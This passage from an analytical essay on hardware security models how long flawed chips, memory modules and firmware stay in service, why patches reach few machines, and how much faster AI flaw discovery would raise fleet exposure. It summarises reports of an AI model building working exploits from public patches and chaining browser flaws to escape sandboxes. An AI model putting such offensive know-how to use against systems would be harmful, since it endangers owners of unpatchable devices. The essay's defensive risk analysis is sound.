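These periods are how long companies plan to use their equipment. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) points out that accounting rules define an asset's useful life as how long a particular company expects to use it, so two companies can give different figures for the same machine. Companies also change these plans. Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it decided to retire early.

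Investors argue about whether depreciation periods are too long. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) in April thinks AI hardware stops paying for itself well before five or six years. Even if that is right, a security flaw remains for as long as the chip is in use, which may be longer. A chip that no longer earns back its cost may still run less demanding work, and a server can stay switched on after its book value reaches zero.

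In the Rowhammer tests that volunteers ran for Heckel and colleagues, nearly a third of the results came from machines with DDR3 memory, which DDR4 began to replace in new PCs about a decade earlier. Some volunteers may have chosen old computers on purpose, so the share of all working computers that use DDR3 is probably lower.

The available figures for other equipment measure different things. Those below for PCs and industrial controllers are typical lifetimes from NIST's guide to securing industrial systems. The car figure, from S&P Global Mobility, is the average age of American cars and light trucks in 2025. The phone figure is only a rough estimate.

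| Equipment | Service life | What the figure measures | How long the maker provides support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud servers | 5 to 6 years | Accounting life at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | No standard period, and large operators can negotiate their own |
| Office PCs | 3 to 5 years | Typical life of office IT | About ten years for Windows 10, but firmware support varies by PC maker |
| Phones | About 3 years, longer if resold | Time with one owner | Seven years for Google's Pixel 8 and later, often less for cheap phones |
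| Network equipment | 5 to 6 years | Accounting life at Amazon | Cisco normally stops five years after it stops selling a model |
| Cars | 12.8 years | Average age of those on the road | No standard period |
| Industrial controllers | 10 to 15 years | Typical life | Varies by maker and model |

The average age of cars, 12.8 years, understates how long they last because it includes new cars as well as old ones. If sales were steady and every car lasted equally long, that average would mean a life of about 25 years. Real lifetimes vary, so the typical life is shorter, but a modem in a new car could easily still be in use in the 2040s.

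Support periods also start at different times. Google counts its seven years from the date a phone first goes on sale, so someone who buys one two years later gets five. Cisco counts from the end of sales, so even the last buyers get the full period. A computer with a supported operating system may still not get fixes for its chip. AMD left its oldest Ryzen desktop processors out of its Sinkclose fixes, whatever version of Windows they were running.

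### Memory modules that outlive their servers

A server's parts may stay in use after the server is retired. In 2025, Amazon began using robots to take old servers apart so it could reuse or recycle the components. Taneja and Qureshi say that the largest cloud companies increasingly reuse memory modules this way, and that DDR5 modules now vulnerable to Rowhammer "may remain in use for more than a decade".

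A DDR5 module bought in 2024 could plausibly stay in use until 2036 if it spent six years in each of two servers. The main limit on reuse is compatibility, because a DDR5 module doesn't fit a slot made for another generation of memory. Reuse therefore depends on operators continuing to run servers that take DDR5, or on adapters that let newer servers use it.

A reused module keeps its weak cells and its built-in defence, even if Phoenix defeated that defence, but its new server has a different memory controller. If that controller has a good Rowhammer defence, as Microsoft tried to provide in the Cobalt 200, the module may be safer than before. If it doesn't, the module is as exposed as before, and an operator who judges risk by the age of its servers will overlook the old modules inside them.

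### From the chip vendor to the restart

A firmware fix has to pass through several companies before it protects a machine, and it can stall with any of them:

1. The chip vendor writes and tests the fix. It may leave out older chips.
2. The maker of the board or computer adds the fix to its own firmware, then tests and signs the result. It has to repeat this for every affected model, including those it no longer sells and earns nothing from.
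3. The owner has to learn that the update exists. A careful company then tries it on a few machines first, since a failed firmware update can leave a computer unable to start.
4. The owner installs it and restarts the machine, which interrupts whatever it was doing.
5. Someone checks that the new version is actually running.

The operating system can sometimes load new microcode, so users don't have to wait for the board maker. But some fixes, such as the one for EntrySign, still need a new BIOS.

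For Mior and Skyfall, for example, AMD planned to release the platform firmware three or four months after its fixes for the chips. Owners had to wait at least that long before step 3 could begin, and longer if their server's maker was slow.

The share of machines that end up protected is the product of the success rates at each step. In a hypothetical case, a vendor provides a fix for 90% of the affected machines, board makers release the update for 70% of those, and owners install it on half of those. Only about 32% (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5) end up protected. Even if every owner installed the available updates, 37% of the machines would still be vulnerable, so a campaign to make owners install updates can solve only part of the problem.

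Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw it repairs. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview worked from public patches for Windows and Firefox. It found ways to crash Windows using 18 of 21 kernel flaws and built eight working exploits from the kernel patches, each for roughly $2,000. The slowest took about 5.7 hours. It also built eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches. Anthropic tested only ordinary software, but anyone can usually download a BIOS update and compare it with the previous version, so the method probably works on much firmware too. Encrypted updates should be harder to analyse. Exploits that are ready within hours are a modest problem for software that updates itself overnight, but a serious one for firmware that takes months to reach device owners.

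### How many machines get the fix?

Apple's computers should be close to the best case for firmware updates, because Apple makes both the hardware and the operating system and delivers firmware with its ordinary updates. In 2017, the security company Duo compared the firmware on about 73,000 Macs with the version each should have had, given its model and operating system. On average, 4.2% had the wrong version, but for one iMac model from late 2015 the share was 43%. Many of these owners had presumably installed the update they were offered and had no reason to suspect that its firmware part had failed, which is why the last step in the list above matters.

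Server management controllers are a harder case because their owners usually have to update them separately. In Moore's internet survey, an attacker could take over about one device in 50 without logging in, even without using the new flaws Moore had found. That figure counts only the most dangerous kind of flaw, so it can leave out devices that lack many other fixes.

The July 2026 survey of IPMI is better evidence of owners' habits, because owners can often turn the protocol off or keep it off the internet. Thirteen years after Farmer described IPMI's password weakness, most of the exposed interfaces still had it. The survey doesn't include servers that owners had already disconnected to deal with the weakness, so the share of all servers that have it must be lower.

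Researchers at the University of Cambridge collected data from about 20,000 Android devices between 2011 and 2015. On average, 87.7% of them were exposed to at least one of 11 known critical flaws. Manufacturers were the main obstacle, because many phones had no update available. Android's monthly security updates began as the study ended, so the situation has probably improved a good deal. But Google fixed the four worst modem flaws of 2023 on its own Pixels while owners of some other phones were still waiting, which suggests that the problem of missing updates hasn't disappeared.

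None of these studies measures how many processors are running current microcode. Linux reports the status of known processor flaws on each machine, so a company can easily count its own vulnerable machines. Published counts from a few large companies would be more useful than another survey asking administrators whether they patch promptly.

### Cloud operators and owners of unsupported devices

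A large cloud operator has three ways to deal with a flawed server. It can move the customers' virtual machines to another host and restart the emptied server with new firmware, often without the customers noticing. If there is no fix yet, it can stop unrelated customers from sharing the affected machines. It can also retire the machines. Amazon's early retirements show that a company of that size can choose to write off nearly a billion dollars of equipment, though as far as its accounts show, they weren't a response to a security flaw.

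An operator can't patch the operating system inside a customer's virtual machine, though some of the flaws in AMD's newest server chips need such a patch. It also couldn't replace most of its fleet (all the machines it has in service) in a few months, because chip makers couldn't supply enough new chips.

Owners of unsupported devices have much less choice. Someone with one of the old AMD processors that Domas attacked can't get a fix, so they can only avoid running untrusted programs or buy another computer. A factory can put an old controller on a separate network, but replacing it may mean stopping production and retesting the whole line. Most car owners don't know which modem their car contains.

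Still, an old device isn't always in more danger than a patched cloud server. To exploit Spectre or Rowhammer, an attacker needs to run a program on the target machine. Cloud companies let customers do this, but a factory controller that runs only its maker's program doesn't. The worst combination is an unsupported device with a flaw that someone can exploit over the network or by radio, such as a management controller exposed to the internet or a modem in a ten-year-old car.

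### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Even when a patch is possible, someone has to write it. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos and other Claude models to find flaws in important software. The company keeps a public ledger of the flaws found in open-source programs, many of which depend on volunteers. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), as of 2 November the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the programs' maintainers. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

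The true share is probably higher. Anthropic (2026) also counts every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied, which gives 629 out of 5,087, or about 12%. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, explains that the 217 are the flaws among those 629 that the ledger marks as fixed.

The trend looks worse. VulnCheck, which sells data about security flaws, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's total rose by 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. The comparison is a little unfair to the maintainers because most of the new findings were candidates that nobody had yet reported to them. More than 60% of the ledger's entries were also less than two months old, and Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally.

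Checking the findings is also a bottleneck. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it doesn't have enough people to check the rest. It has sent maintainers 3,225 reports without outside review, sometimes at their request, so they have to check these themselves. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, had published 34 of the reports he received. He had rejected 19 because they weren't security flaws, rated six as minor, and still had nine to assess. Some of the 4,866 unfixed reports therefore need no repair, but someone has to read them to find out which.

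Careful preparation of reports seems to help get flaws fixed. KIberblick, which runs a small search for flaws, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 it reported. It attributes this to checking each flaw and including a reproducible proof. This isn't a fair comparison with Anthropic's programme, because KIberblick chose its own projects and had far fewer reports to prepare.

Vendors with more money and staff can also fix more flaws. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, had more than five times its usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Intel and AMD could probably do the same with their own firmware. A motherboard maker with hundreds of discontinued models is more like the volunteers, with many reports and nobody paying for the work. The 629 fixes Anthropic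 counted have been released, but with firmware, the owner still has to install the update and restart the machine.

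## What superhuman discovery would do to a deployed fleet

Because no patch can fully close a residual flaw, how much of a fleet it exposes depends on how soon someone finds it and how long the machines stay in use afterwards. AI that was far better than people at finding such flaws would find them sooner, but operators would not retire the machines any sooner.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose that people find residual flaws of a given strength at an average rate of *r* per year in each hardware generation, starting when it goes on sale. Owners buy each device when its generation is new, use it for *L* years and replace devices steadily, so the fleet contains equal numbers of every age up to *L*. If discoveries come at random times, the chance that a generation has gone *a* years without one is e^(−*ra*). Averaging this over all ages gives the share of the fleet with no known residual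 flaw. The rest has at least one:

share exposed = 1 − (1 − e^(−*rL*)) / (*rL*)

The rates in the table are illustrative, not measurements, and *L* is eight years.

| Kind of flaw | Speed of discovery | Finds per generation (*r*) | Share of fleet exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, needs local code | Today's | One every two years | 75% |
| Common, needs local code | Ten times faster | Five a year | 97.5% |
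| Rare, usable remotely | Today's | One a century | 4% |
| Rare, usable remotely | Ten times faster | One a decade | 31% |
| Rare, usable remotely | A hundred times faster | One a year | 88% |

Faster discovery matters most for the rare, strong flaws. Three quarters of the machines already have a known flaw of the common kind, so that share can't rise much. A tenfold speed-up in discovery multiplies the share exposed to the rare kind by eight.

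More common flaws would still be a nuisance. The average device has *rL*/2 known flaws, so finding flaws ten times as fast would raise that number from two to 20. If each flaw needed a workaround that slowed the machine by 2%, two workarounds would reduce its speed by 4% and 20 would reduce it by a third.

Nobody knows the rate for rare, remote flaws. The nearest example is probably the password weakness in IPMI, which comes from a written standard, not a chip. If researchers had watched 20 hardware generations for eight years each and found nothing, that would show with 95% confidence only that *r* was below about 0.019. It would also be little evidence of what a better searcher could find. A hundredfold speed-up in finding flaws seems more plausible for boot ROM code than for Rowhammer, where measurements are slow.

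### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Faster search will uncover more flaws only if there are more to find. Security researchers have argued for more than 20 years about whether there are, mostly with evidence from software.

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) compared how the rate of discovery would behave if the stock of flaws were effectively endless or finite. With an endless stock, people keep finding flaws at a constant rate. With a finite stock, if developers fix each flaw, the rate falls over time as *Nb*e^(−*bt*), where *N* is the original number of flaws and *b* is the rate at which searchers find each one. Rescorla followed four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, through a public database and found no significant decline in any of them. He also grouped flaws by the year in which programmers introduced them, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.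 Ignoring biases in the data, an assumption that favored the case for fixing flaws, he estimated that it took about two and a half years to find half of them.

The database often had the wrong date for a flaw's first appearance. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter dated the flaws from OpenBSD's source code and got a different answer. Of the flaws already in the system in May 1998, 58 were reported in the first half of their seven-and-a-half-year study and 28 in the second, and they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the total. They couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline may reflect fading interest. But Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both programs became more secure with age, although newer code was not necessarily better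 than old.

Whether flaws are sparse or plentiful affects what governments should do with the ones they find. Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, pointed out that if flaws are sparse, fixing one may take a weapon away from an adversary. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, and fixing a few makes little difference. He thought they were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. The security writer Dan Geer thought they were scarce enough for the American government to buy them all. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes both men and concludes that deployed software always contains more flaws.

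Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) offers a compromise that fits much of this evidence. Flaws are sparse in heavily studied programs such as Chrome, but there is so much other code that the world never runs out of them. AI may now be changing how much of that code is studied. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 LessWrong post, offers a best guess that Claude Mythos Preview and earlier tools have together found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the programs they reviewed, and asks other specialists for their estimates.

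Hardware seems to contain many weak flaws. TREVEX found a new leak in AMD chips that experts had studied for nine years, and DejaVuzz found new flaws in a processor core that several other tools had already tested. There is much less evidence about strong flaws. Few boot ROM flaws as serious as checkm8 are public, but few people have been able to read boot ROM code.

### What happens when the flaws run out?

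*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models companies whose software keeps acquiring new flaws, so the supply never runs out. A chip's circuits don't change after manufacture, so its stock of hardware flaws must be finite. Running out of flaws to find is good news in software because developers fix flaws as people find them, but a chip still has all its residual flaws after searchers have found them.

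A finite stock of flaws therefore limits exposure only if some generations have no flaw of that kind. Suppose one generation in five has a single rare, remote flaw and the others have none. If searchers find each flaw at a rate of 5% a year, they average one find per generation per century, as in the table, and 3.5% of the fleet is exposed, almost the same as before. If search is ten times faster, the share rises to 15%. If it is a hundred times faster, the share is 19.5%, compared with 88% for an endless stock.

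Past experience can't show which version is right, because at today's speed the two differ by less than half a percentage point. The best evidence would come from an intensive search of several generations by someone with the design files. If the search found strong flaws in some generations but not in others searched equally hard, the stock of such flaws would probably be small.

### Flaws shared by a whole product line

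The model treats each generation separately, but vendors reuse designs. VMScape affected every generation of AMD's Zen processors, and the mislabelled predictions affected Intel chips going back to 2018.

Suppose instead that all of a vendor's chips share every flaw, and that the vendor fixes each flaw in new chips as soon as someone finds it. A discovery then exposes the whole fleet at once, and exposure falls to zero over the next eight years as owners replace their machines. The long-run average share of machines exposed is the same as before. With one rare flaw a century, it is still 4%, but the fleet has no exposure for 92% of the time and about half its machines exposed, on average, during the other 8%.

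A Lawfare essay on Heartbleed argues that internet-scale failure is possible only in a monoculture, where nearly everyone depends on the same product. Buying from two vendors is the obvious protection. If one flaw a century is found in each vendor's machines, some machines are exposed about 15% of the time, but both vendors' machines are exposed at once only 0.6% of the time. This protection weakens as flaws are found faster. At one flaw a decade from each vendor, both are exposed 30% of the time, and at one a year, they nearly always are.

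### Flaws that the finder keeps secret

Owners can count only published flaws. If searchers find one rare flaw per decade in each hardware generation and keep half of them secret, published flaws affect 18% of the fleet, while published and secret flaws together affect 31%.

An undisclosed flaw doesn't always stay secret. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years before two researchers, according to Schneier, found it independently within two days of each other. Rescorla's most favourable curve gives a 22% chance that someone else will find a given software flaw within a year. If everyone searched ten times faster, the chance would be 92%.

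Rescorla also worked out when publishing a flaw reduces the damage from break-ins. Let *p* be the chance that a criminal would otherwise find it, *S* the damage from secret use and *D* the damage after publication. Publishing helps only if *p*(*S* + *D*) is greater than *D*, so faster search strengthens the case for publishing. If we count only rediscoveries within a year and assume, as Rescorla does, that criminals make all of them, *S* must exceed 3.5 times *D* at the slower speed, but only about a tenth of *D* at the faster one.

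Residual flaws complicate this because no patch exists to bring *D* down. But the formula leaves out what owners and designers can do once they know about a flaw. A cloud company can separate its customers, and the chipmaker can correct the next generation.

Attackers also have reason to hoard residual flaws. A flaw in a boot ROM can keep working for years after it becomes public, whereas a software flaw loses most of its value once the developer learns of it and users update. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects AI to clear away the obvious software flaws first, which would make the remaining ones more valuable. He thinks attackers would then look for flaws that nobody else can find, as intelligence agencies do now, and use them either sparingly, to avoid detection, or widely, to make as much money as possible before a patch arrives. An attacker has less reason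 to hurry with a residual flaw, because no patch can fully close it.

### Will defenders win in the long run?

Carlini and colleagues expect that powerful AI may favour attackers at first but will eventually favour defenders, because developers will use it to "fix bugs before new code ever ships". They compare it to fuzzers, which people once worried would help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but developers now rely on them to protect widely used software.

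Finding flaws can also make new chips safer, because designers can search for them before production. But fuzzing made existing software safer because developers could send out fixes for what it found, and they have no complete fix to send for a residual flaw in a deployed chip.

In the most favourable case, every chip sold from now on is free of rare, remote flaws. If people start finding such flaws in older chips a hundred times faster, exposure in a fleet with an eight-year life rises from 4% to 56% after one year and about 65% after two. It then falls as old machines retire, to 49% after four years and zero after eight. With a tenfold speed-up, exposure peaks at only about 17%, after three to four years. Carlini and colleagues' argument holds in both cases, but the fleet has to get through the peak first. They expect a difficult transition and advise owners of old but critical hardware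 to prepare for it now.

Designers are unlikely to catch every flaw. If they removed 75% of the flaws, about what *Vulnerabilities and exploits* guesses for software, and outsiders found the rest a hundred times faster than today, 57% of the fleet would be permanently exposed. Designers would have to remove 99% of the flaws to bring exposure back to 4%.

Timing also puts the chip designer at a disadvantage. A chip that passes a search by the best AI system of 2027 will still be in use in 2035, when attackers may have much better systems. A software developer can search again each year with the newest model and fix what it finds, but a chip maker can only apply the results to its next product. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* notes that two people who examine the same code with the same model will probably find many of the same flaws. This may partly offset the disadvantage, because a designer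 whose model is as good as the attacker's should remove much of what the attacker would find.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows how much slow repair matters. It models an attacker who decides how much effort to spend on searching, given what the defender is already doing. The attacker gives up if the defender's discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate exceeds a threshold, which rises with the target's value and the productivity of the attacker's search. Otherwise, the chance of a compromise is 1 minus the square root of the ratio of that product to the threshold.

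Suppose a defender who repairs flaws in a month on average can barely deter the attacker. If the only repair is to replace the machine, which takes four years on average, the product is 48 times smaller and the chance of a compromise is 86%. The defender could offset this by finding flaws 48 times faster, but that makes little sense for hardware, where knowing about a flaw doesn't speed up the replacement.

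*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. Old hardware eventually goes out of service, so the total can't be infinite, but it can be large, since activity that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years.

Operators can mitigate a few hardware flaws without retiring the affected parts. They can move old memory modules to a server with a better memory controller, and Taneja and Qureshi describe a version of their proposed controller that guarantees enough refreshes without relying on random choices. No comparable option exists for flaws in a boot ROM or a processor's branch predictor.

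### From a known flaw to a break-in

Attackers won't necessarily break into an exposed machine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that an attacker has to find a weakness and then develop an exploit for it. Attackers also have limited time. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* counts about 4,000 software flaws rated critical in 2025, while CISA added only about 240 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers use. The post attributes most of the gap to a shortage of labour, which AI would relieve.

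Most hardware flaws are also only one step in a longer attack. An intruder might enter a company's own server remotely, exploit a local processor or memory flaw to gain control of the kernel, and then change the firmware to keep access.

If an attacker has a 2% chance per year of getting into a machine, a 30% chance of then exploiting the local flaw, and a 20% chance of then persisting, the whole chain succeeds on 0.12% of machines a year. Remote entry is the main limit on this server, because ten times as many remote entries would raise the rate to 1.2%, while a local flaw that always worked would raise it only to 0.4%.

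An attacker can run code on a shared cloud server by renting a virtual machine, though getting onto the same server as a particular victim takes more work. How far the attacker gets then depends on the flaws that can be exploited from that virtual machine. The attacker may not need to keep access, because reading an encryption key once can be enough. For a spy who wants to stay for months, keeping access may be the hardest part.

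How much a local hardware flaw matters also depends on whether attackers can use ordinary software bugs instead. If a kernel bug would work 50% of the time and a hardware flaw 30%, and the two are independent, at least one works 65% of the time. If AI helps developers fix so many kernel bugs that they work only 5% of the time, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 34%, nearly all of it from the hardware flaw. Better software therefore makes the machine safer but its hardware flaws more important. Operation Triangulation fits this pattern.

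If software fixes also closed most of the ways attackers get in remotely, many hardware flaws that require local access would do little harm, which is a good argument for Carlini and colleagues' optimism. But Schneier expects attackers to rely more on deceiving people and stealing their passwords, which software updates cannot entirely prevent.

AI can increasingly carry out whole attack chains. Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped two layers of sandbox. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version completed two simulated attacks set by Britain's AI Security Institute, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. These results concern software and test environments, but they suggest that an attacker with a good hardware flaw would have less trouble with the rest of the chain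 than in the past.

### A cloud, a phone population and a power utility

The effect on a real fleet depends on how long its machines last and which step of an attack is hardest. The table repeats the favourable case, in which new chips are free of flaws and rare flaws in old chips are found a hundred times faster. It assumes that cloud servers last six years, phones four (allowing for some resale) and a utility's controllers 15. The figures show exposure to a known flaw, not break-ins.

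| Fleet | At the start | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud servers | 3% | 58% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Phones | 2% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Power utility | 7% | 76% | 72% | 47% | 20% |

A cloud company has the most to fear from common, local flaws, because its customers include strangers who run their own programs. At today's illustrative rate, about two thirds of a six-year fleet would already have one. The company also has large numbers of identical machines, so one flaw can affect much of the fleet at once. But it can separate customers or retire machines early, which most other owners can't. Its worst case is probably a flaw in its most common processor that lets one virtual machine read another and has no workable mitigation.

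Phones also run apps and web pages from strangers, but their operating systems confine this code closely, and an attacker usually has to get through several layers of software first. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, write that defenders will probably win on phones because phones are easy to patch. It also helps that phones are replaced often. But a cheap phone that passes to a second owner may stay in use long after its maker stops sending updates, and an ordinary modem bug is then as permanent as a flaw in the silicon.

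A power utility's controllers, by contrast, seldom run anyone else's programs, so Spectre and Rowhammer matter little there. The danger is a flaw that someone can use over the network, or a local flaw combined with a way in through the utility's office computers. Schneier warns that industrial equipment tends to run old, poor-quality software, some of which can't be patched. He and Raghavan expect "a few years of constant hacks" before things settle down, but in a fleet replaced over 15 years, nearly half the equipment would still be exposed after eight.

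The utility's office computers need more and more updates. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), Microsoft's monthly patches covered 169 flaws in April 2026 and 622 in July. An operator that tests each update before installing it could easily fall behind on the computers an intruder would use to reach the controllers. For most utilities, keeping the office and controller networks apart would probably prevent more break-ins over the next few years than replacing controllers early, though any controller that someone can reach from the internet should be replaced first.
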